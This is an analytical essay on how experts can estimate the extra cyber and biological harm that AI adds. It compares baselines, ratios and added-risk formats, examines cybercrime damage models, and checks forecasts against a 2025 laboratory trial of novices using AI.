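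Harm that would have occurred anyway by another route can make a real cause look harmless. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, show that this is more common when the routes share an ingredient. If each ingredient is present in 40% of people, 6.4% of those exposed complete two routes that share nothing, but 16% complete two that share an ingredient. A criminal with a motive and a chosen victim already has much of what an attack needs, whether the rest comes from AI or from a hired hacker. Some AI-assisted crime would therefore probably have happened anyway and adds nothing to D.

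Shares for different causes can also add up to more than 100%. Some lung cancers require both asbestos and smoking, so all of those cancers can be attributed to each cause. Similarly, if an attack requires both an AI model and a stolen password, an expert can correctly attribute 100% of it to each. Adding separate estimates for several technologies would then count the same harm more than once.

#### When the share is the better question

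Despite these difficulties, the share of events has a practical advantage for cybercrime in late 2026. Statistics now cover a world with AI, so they can be used to estimate p1, which an analyst needs to turn a share into D. Turning a ratio into D requires p0 instead. In the earlier invented example, criminals cause $150 billion of damage a year and would cause $100 billion without AI. If an expert says that a third of today's damage is due to AI, the analyst can calculate the $50 billion without knowing the $100 billion, provided the third is net of any damage AI prevents.

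The share is also easier to estimate than the ratio when AI is responsible for nearly all of a harm. A share of 99% corresponds to a ratio of 100, and a share of 95% to a ratio of 20. If p1 is known, an expert who says 95% instead of 99% lowers D by only 4%. For small uplifts, the share is no easier to estimate than the ratio, since an expert who says 10% instead of 5% doubles D.

### Counting added attempts

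*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates added harm from the extra attacks that AI makes possible, in order to compare developers' thresholds for cyber risk in a single unit. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's describes what a model can do. As an example, the paper estimates the damage that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add each year if it were open to the public.

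They start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year. They treat this as the baseline without AI and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they multiply the number of existing attempts by the percentage that AI adds, the success rate of the added attempts, and the damage per success. Four of the ten are shown here.

| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Added by AI | Success rate of added attempts | Damage per success | Added damage a year |
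|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |
| All ten kinds | | | | | $67.9 billion |

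The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten runs. Most of the other figures are the researchers' own placeholders, which they want to replace with incident data, audits and estimates elicited through the IDEA protocol.

Treating the added attempts separately helps because newcomers may be less skilled than existing attackers. If 5,000 new attempts against large companies succeed 20% of the time, and the existing 50,000 still succeed half the time, successes rise from 25,000 to 26,000 while the overall success rate falls from 50% to 47%. An analyst who asked only for success rates with and without AI might conclude that AI had made attackers less effective.

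#### What the $67.9 billion leaves out

The calculation applies the higher success rates only to the added attempts, so it includes no gains to existing attackers. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless describe it as covering higher success rates as well as more attacks. If the success rate of existing attackers of large companies also rose from 50% to 60%, they would succeed 5,000 more times a year and do another $20 billion of damage, more than the $12 billion from new attempts. In six of the ten kinds of attack, the added attempts succeed more often than existing ones do. Extending the higher rates to existing attackers in all six would add $96.5 billion to the $67.9 billion. Existing attackers may well gain less than that, but it is a strong assumption that they gain nothing.

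The calculation also leaves out harm that AI prevents, as the researchers acknowledge. In one test, they assume that better defences cancel half the added damage from the four simplest and most common kinds of attack, which lowers the total to $43.1 billion. But AI defences would also stop some of the attacks that happen without AI. If these defences prevented 12% of all cybercrime damage, including the damage AI adds, AI would add no net damage.

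The total depends little on the capability that the test measured. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still get an estimate of $49.9 billion, because the figures for phishing and other simple crimes don't depend on the test.

#### A baseline after all

Anterola and colleagues' estimate of added harm depends on a baseline, although such an estimate isn't supposed to need one. They express the added attempts as percentages of existing ones, so the added damage is always 13.6% of the baseline, which is equivalent to asking for a ratio of 1.136. The 90% interval for the baseline runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the added damage runs from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. An expert who could estimate the 5,000 extra attempts as an absolute number, without thinking of them as a tenth of the present total, would avoid this dependence on the baseline.

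For public access, even the lowest total is far above the benchmark the researchers use, $1 billion a year, so the uncertainty doesn't change the comparison. To get below the benchmark, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to 1.5% of its level under public access (0.7% to 7.4% across the range of baselines).

The benchmark is only a rough comparison. It comes from SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that covers single incidents causing over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The $67.9 billion is a yearly total of mostly small losses, and the researchers caution that a total above $1 billion doesn't meet the legal definition. Only two of their ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion per success on average. By their figures, AI would add one such success about every 380 years.

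Anterola and colleagues don't give a figure for biological risk, partly because the base rate is close to zero. A percentage increase on such a low rate doesn't help an expert, but an absolute number of added attempts might. Righetti's central values, for example, imply that AI would lead to about 0.05 more attempts a year by people capable of making a virus, or one every 20 years. With his 20% chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, this adds about 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of one. Experts can debate whether AI would add one attempt every 20 years without first agreeing on how many there are now.

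#### Estimating uplift from time saved

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, estimate the effect of AI on a fixed number of attempts. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In theirs, experts estimate how long novices are willing to spend on an attempt and how their chance of success grows with the time they spend. AI shortens the work, and safeguards cost the user some of the time saved. The added harm is

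attempts per year × damage per success × (average success rate with AI − average success rate without it).

Suppose one novice a year attempts a large-scale attack and is equally likely to give up after one month or after six. Without AI, the chance of success is 0.1% after one month, 0.4% after two, 2% after six and 4% after twelve. If AI halves the time needed for everything, one month of work with AI achieves as much as two months without it, and six months as much as twelve. The average chance of success rises from 1.05% to 2.2%, so AI adds 1.15 percentage points to the yearly risk.

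This assumes that AI affects the risk only through time and that the number of attempts stays the same. If easier attacks led to three attempts every two years instead of two, AI would add 2.25 points, almost twice as much. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. They also call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

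Anterola and colleagues count new attempts but not what existing attackers gain. Clymer and colleagues do the reverse, so comparing the two results as estimates of "uplift" would mean comparing different parts of it.

### Objections to the direct question

In any of these calculations, a channel that nobody lists counts as zero. This is a serious weakness, because no single factor was the main source of uplift across the nine cybercrime scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Adding up separately estimated effects can also understate the added harm. If AI triples both the number of attempts and their success rate, the added harm is eight times the baseline, but each change on its own would add only twice the baseline, for a sum of four times.

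An expert who estimates p1 by starting from p0 and adjusting for what AI changes can also forget a channel. But an expert who estimates p1 as a whole, perhaps by comparison with other kinds of crime, may allow for effects they couldn't have named. That is a reason to keep asking for p1 even when the added harm is the main interest.

Another objection is that asking "how many more?" assumes an increase. Suppose a model has no effect, and experts' unbiased impressions of D are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If everyone with a negative impression answers "none", the panel's average will be 0.08 points even though the true effect is zero. The median is safer here because it would still be zero. Better still, the organiser can ask whether the number would be higher, lower or the same before asking by how much, or can ask separately about harms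 caused and prevented. The assumption of an increase also explains part of the advantage in the opening example, where no expert got the sign wrong. When a question rules out negative answers, the sign will be right whenever the true effect is positive, whatever the experts know.

Experts might also answer the direct question by imagining the two levels and subtracting them. Their errors in p0 and p1 would then affect D as before, but nobody could see those errors because the expert would report only the result. This seems likely for a harm such as a large epidemic, where few people have any intuition for a difference of 0.3 percentage points. It is less likely for added attempts, since an expert can think about who would newly try an attack without estimating how many people already do. Asking experts how they arrived at their answers would help show whether they subtracted, though people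 don't always know.

### Checking the answers against one another

None of the formats is clearly best, so it makes sense to ask each expert for p0, R and D. The three answers must satisfy D = p0 × (R − 1), but they often won't if the expert estimates them separately. Suppose an expert puts the yearly risk without AI at 0.3%, says that AI makes the harm three times as likely, and estimates the added risk at 0.2 percentage points. The first two answers imply an added risk of 0.6 points. If the harm would kill 100,000 people, the expert's direct estimate implies 200 expected added deaths a year, while the other two answers imply 600.

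The organiser shows the expert the conflict and what each way of resolving it would mean.

| Answer to change | p0 | R | D (points) | Implied p1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1% | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3% |
| Ratio | 0.3% | 1.67 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Added harm | 0.3% | 3 | 0.6 | 0.9% |

The expert may find one of these obviously wrong or settle on values in between. Seeing p1 helps because someone who has never thought about 0.2 points may still have a view on whether 0.9% a year is believable. If the conflict arose because the expert considered only the harms AI causes, they can now subtract the harms it prevents.

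Righetti used part of this procedure. He showed his reviewers what their parameter values implied and pointed out clear errors or inconsistencies in their answers so they could correct them. They didn't estimate the ratio or the added harm as separate quantities, though, so he could check their parameters against their totals but couldn't compare answers given in different formats.

Question order matters more here than usual, because an expert who has already given p0 and R can calculate D, and the third answer then agrees with the others without adding information. The organiser can ask for D first or vary the order across the panel, and should not show anyone the implied values until all three answers are in.

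The size of the conflict indicates how uncertain the expert's judgments are. Statisticians have studied how to reconcile one person's inconsistent probabilities since at least the 1970s, and *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) argues that the need to do so points to uncertainty in the judgments. If an expert's two routes to D give 0.2 and 0.6 points and the expert trusts both equally, the geometric mean of 0.35 is a reasonable best guess, and the range should extend at least from 0.2 to 0.6. Revising one answer to match the other doesn't justify narrowing the range to 0.55 to 0.65.

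Checking whether two formats give the same answer can't establish which is more accurate. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) compares AI classifiers' probabilities for broad categories with the sums of their probabilities for the narrower labels within them. Replacing the direct answers with these sums made one classifier more accurate, even though the two sets of answers differed substantially, and made another less accurate. Anterola and colleagues' model contains a similar conflict. The test result gives a 60% success rate for attacks on large companies, but multiplying their estimates for the separate steps gives 8.4%. They use the 60% and report the sevenfold gap as an open question.

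Answers can also be consistent and wrong. A baseline of 3%, a ratio of 3 and an addition of 6 points fit together even if the true baseline is 0.3%. The check catches errors that affect one answer and not the others, such as a misread unit or a forgotten channel. Organisers should keep the original answers as well as the revised ones. If most of a panel keeps its ratios and changes its estimates of added harm, the experts evidently trust the ratios more, and a later panel could concentrate on ratios.

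## Forecasts of uplift checked against a laboratory trial

Researchers cannot check a forecast of a once-in-centuries epidemic within a few years, but they can measure whether AI helps people with some of the skills involved in causing one. In 2025, forecasters predicted how participants in an experiment of this type would perform with and without AI. Their predictions can be compared with the measured uplift, which is rarely possible in this field.

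Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the experiment from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone with minimal instructions. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for the skills needed to build a dangerous virus.

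Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). If p0 and p1 stand for these success rates instead of probabilities of harm, D is −1.4 percentage points and R is 0.79.

### The best forecasters depend on the measure

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both success rates. The table gives their median answers and the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many participants to recruit.

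| Source | p0 | p1 | D (points) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 8.0 | 1.98 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group overestimated both success rates and the difference between them, but by very different amounts.

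| Source | Error in p0 (points) | Error in p1 (points) | Error in D (points) | Predicted R divided by measured R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | +1.6 | +11.0 | +9.4 | 2.5 |
| Virologists | +23.4 | +34.8 | +11.4 | 1.7 |
| All 77 forecasters | +5.4 | +21.8 | +16.4 | 2.8 |
| Trial planners | +12.2 | +35.2 | +23.0 | 2.7 |

The superforecasters came closest on both levels, p0 and p1, and on D. The virologists did worst of the three groups on the levels but came closest on R. They had overestimated p0 by a factor of 4.6 and p1 by a factor of 7.7, so most of the error cancelled in the ratio. The superforecasters had p0 nearly right, so most of their threefold error in p1 remained in R.

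Suppose an analyst had known the true baseline of 6.6% and needed only the effect of AI from the forecasters. Multiplying the baseline by the forecasters' ratio gives a p1 of 8.8% for the virologists and 13% for the superforecasters, so the virologists' result is closer to the measured 5.2%. Adding D to the baseline instead gives 16.6% for the virologists and 14.6% for the superforecasters, which makes the superforecasters' result closer.

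The virologists' low ratio may come from overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI, so it doesn't show that virologists understand AI's effect better than superforecasters do. A virologist who expected AI to help ten more people in every hundred, however hard the tasks were, would have given a ratio of 1.33 from a baseline of 30% but 2.5 from a baseline of 6.6%. The groups' ratios are also ratios of medians, which may not match the typical forecaster's own ratio. Parry and colleagues published medians for each condition but not each forecaster's pair of estimates, so readers can't calculate the typical forecaster's ratio or the error correlation.

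The differences between the groups are uncertain. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew samples from their respondents, the order of the three groups' medians stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples. None of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant at the 5% level. All 77 people predicted the same trial, so an unusual result would have made them look better or worse together.

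### What the trial can rule out

The measured uplift is also an estimate with an error. For two separate groups of n0 and n1 people, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

√(p0 × (1 − p0) / n0 + p1 × (1 − p1) / n1).

With 5 successes among 76 people and 4 among 77, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval is −1.4 ± 7.5 points, or −8.8 to 6.1. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and obtained −9.9 to 6.9. Both intervals exclude every value of D that the forecasters and planners gave, though the superforecasters' 8 points is only just outside.

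The 95% interval for R, 0.24 to 2.62, includes every predicted ratio. This is possible because the trial left the baseline uncertain too. For example, true success rates of 4% without AI and 8% with it would fit the data, and AI would then double novices' chances while adding only 4 percentage points. The trial is therefore good evidence against the forecast that AI would help 15 more novices in every hundred to finish, but weak evidence against the forecast that it would double their chances.

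Similarly, Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the result. With two more successes in the AI group, R would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The planners chose a sample large enough for a 90% chance of detecting the rise they expected in the success rate, from 18.8% to 40.4%. At the baseline they found, the sample had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, roughly from 6.6% to 12%.

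Hong and colleagues tried to get more information from the trial by fitting a statistical model to all five tasks (the three core tasks, a pipetting exercise and an RNA measurement). They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This almost equals the virologists' ratio, but the interval includes the superforecasters' ratio and the possibility that AI made no difference. They also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

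#### The separate tasks

The planners had assumed success rates for each core task, which allows a comparison task by task. They made these assumptions to choose a sample size, so the figures aren't pure forecasts.

| Task | Planned rates (p0, p1) | Planned R | Measured rates (p0, p1) | Measured R (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53%, 58% | 1.09 | 55%, 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
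| Assembling DNA | 58.5%, 85.5% | 1.46 | 18%, 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 42%, 63% | 1.50 | 12%, 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |

For producing the virus, the planners overestimated both rates by a factor of about 3.5, but the ratio between them was almost exactly right. For growing cells, they estimated the baseline correctly but underestimated the effect of AI. For assembling DNA, they got both the baseline and the effect wrong. So even within one trial, forecasters could be right about the baseline and wrong about the ratio, or the reverse.

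The cell task produced the clearest sign of a benefit. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, and attendance was not random.

The separate tasks also show that multiplying the success rates of individual steps can be misleading. If success in each task were independent, the measured rates would imply that 1.2% of people without AI and 2.0% with it completed all three, a ratio of 1.6. The actual rates were several times higher, and the ratio was below 1. People who did well at one task probably tended to do well at others, and nobody could attempt the virus task without first succeeding with the cells.

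### Comparing each person with themselves

Much of the uncertainty in such a trial comes from differences between people, since one group may happen to include more participants with steady hands or relevant coursework. If each person instead does one set of tasks with AI and a comparable set without it, these differences largely cancel, for the same reason that an expert's errors in p0 and p1 can cancel.

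Suppose all 153 participants had attempted the core tasks under both conditions, with the same success rates as in the trial. If a person's two results were unrelated, the 95% interval for D would narrow from ±7.5 points to about ±5.3, because each condition would have twice as many people. If the two results had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to about ±3.7. A trial with separate groups would need about 600 people to match that precision.

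Participants learn from their first attempt, so a novice who has grown cells with AI's help is no longer a novice when the internet-only attempt begins. Organisers can use different but equally hard tasks and have half the participants start with AI and half without. This removes the bias only if the first attempt helps the second equally in both orders.

For example, say 50% of people succeed at a task without AI and 60% succeed with it, and practice adds 10 points to the second attempt. Among people who start with AI, 60% succeed with it and 60% then succeed without it, a gap of zero. Among people who start without AI, 50% succeed without it and 70% then succeed with it, a gap of 20 points. The average gap is 10 points, which is the true effect of AI. But if people who start with AI learn nothing from their first attempt, only 50% of them succeed on the second, and their gap is 10 points.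 The average gap is then 15 points, which overstates the effect of AI by half.

Within-person designs are therefore most suitable for short tasks, or for experienced biologists, who differ widely in skill but learn less from one attempt. For an eight-week course of unfamiliar laboratory work, separate groups may still be better, even though they give less precise estimates.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), ten people without a scientific background answered written questions for two months, switching between internet-only access and access to language models from one task to the next. Another 47 people, with a scientific background and programming experience, each had only one kind of access and usually worked on a single longer task.

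### Much larger gains at the computer

In that study, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The tasks concerned biology relevant to biosecurity, but participants did everything on a computer. On three of the four question sets that had expert scores, novices with language models outscored experts who had only the internet.

The laboratory trial may have found so much less uplift because its tasks were different. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a participant in their study could score well by passing on a model's answer. In the laboratory, participants also had to carry out the advice by hand and notice when it was wrong. The choice of models is a less likely explanation, since both studies took place in 2025 and gave participants several of the same systems, including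 OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The two ratios may not measure the same thing. Zhang and colleagues mention a roughly fourfold improvement on one set of questions as their most extreme case, yet their overall figure is 4.16. An average would normally be lower than the most extreme case, so 4.16 may be an odds ratio. If so, it could mean a rise from 20% to 51%, for example, which is an R of about 2.5. That would still be a large effect, but closer to the range consistent with the laboratory trial.

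*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both studies, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If that is right, neither study estimates the uplift for the people most likely to succeed.

#### Would newer models help more?

Many participants in the trial lacked a workable plan, so the low success rates are weaker evidence than they first seemed that laboratory skill was the main obstacle. In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, the organisers recorded 56 of them as having requested the right ones, and 12 succeeded. But when Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reread the participants' notebooks and conversations for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they found that only 29 had used a combination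 of materials and method that could have worked. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 in 29 (41%), not 12 in 56 (21%).

Many of the failures came from a choice that participants could have made correctly at a computer, and the models had often given them bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. It is unclear how many more people would have succeeded with better advice, since the 29 may have been unusually capable. But the improvement is a good reason not to treat the result for mid-2025 models as an estimate for those available in late 2026.

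The forecasters expected slow change. After learning the results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it repeated the trial in 2030. Half of the answers for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. This range is narrow, but the forecasters had all just read the same result, and chance alone could easily move the success rate of a group of 77 by more than that. They also made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures to mistakes that newer models avoid.

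Active Site intends to repeat the trial, but no repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Righetti, who helped run the trial, discusses it in an essay for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. He says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four frontier models in that time. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release.

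### From laboratory skill to outbreak risk

Even a precise measurement of laboratory skill is not an estimate of added harm. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to get from one to the other explicitly. The forecasters first estimated the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, with a median of 0.3%. They then supposed that 25% of novices in a future trial succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in skill therefore raised the estimated risk only about 2.3-fold.

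A simple model can explain the difference. Suppose a share f of the existing risk rises in proportion to novices' skill, while AI doesn't affect the rest, which could include laboratory accidents and attacks by trained biologists. Then

R for harm = 1 + f × (R for skill − 1).

The forecasters' medians fit this equation if f is one third. With the same f, the equation gives a fourfold increase in risk, to 1.2%, if half of the novices succeeded (ten times the 5% rate), which is close to the median forecast of 1.3%. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, though. Someone who hears that AI has made novices five times as successful may also infer that it helps experts more, or that more people will try.

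The same equation also explains why the total risk in Righetti's bioterrorism model nearly tripled when science graduates' laboratory skill rose elevenfold. These graduates account for about 19% of the model's baseline risk, so f is 0.19.

#### What the real result changed

Three months after the original survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, so the median change was zero. These counts contradict Parry and colleagues' statement that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly.

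The fall also cannot be attributed entirely to lower expectations of AI, because the forecasters had also learned that novices without AI did worse than expected, which is a reason to lower p0 as well as p1. To separate the two effects, the organisers would have had to ask for the risk with and without AI both before and after revealing the results.

The trial still gave some evidence on whether a model's test performance translates into practical help for novices. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert expected a fivefold rise in risk if AI matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Participants in the trial could use o3, which had reached that level, but few finished the core tasks. The model's good performance on the test evidently didn't give novices the practical ability that some experts may have associated with it.

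#### Carrying over the gap or the ratio

An analyst using the trial in a risk model also has to choose between D and R. Righetti assumed that 1% of science graduates could make a known virus without AI. The upper end of the trial's interval for D is 6.9 percentage points, and adding this to that 1% gives 7.9%. The upper end of the interval for R is 2.62, and multiplying by this gives only 2.6%. If nothing else in his model changes, the total risk becomes 2.3 times its baseline using D and 1.3 times using R.

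Neither figure is a safe upper limit. The trial's tasks were easier than making a dangerous virus, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. The gain in percentage points may therefore be smaller in a real project, where fewer people can succeed. But a real project also has more steps, and AI could help with each one. If it made each of three successive stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed, which is above the trial's upper limit.
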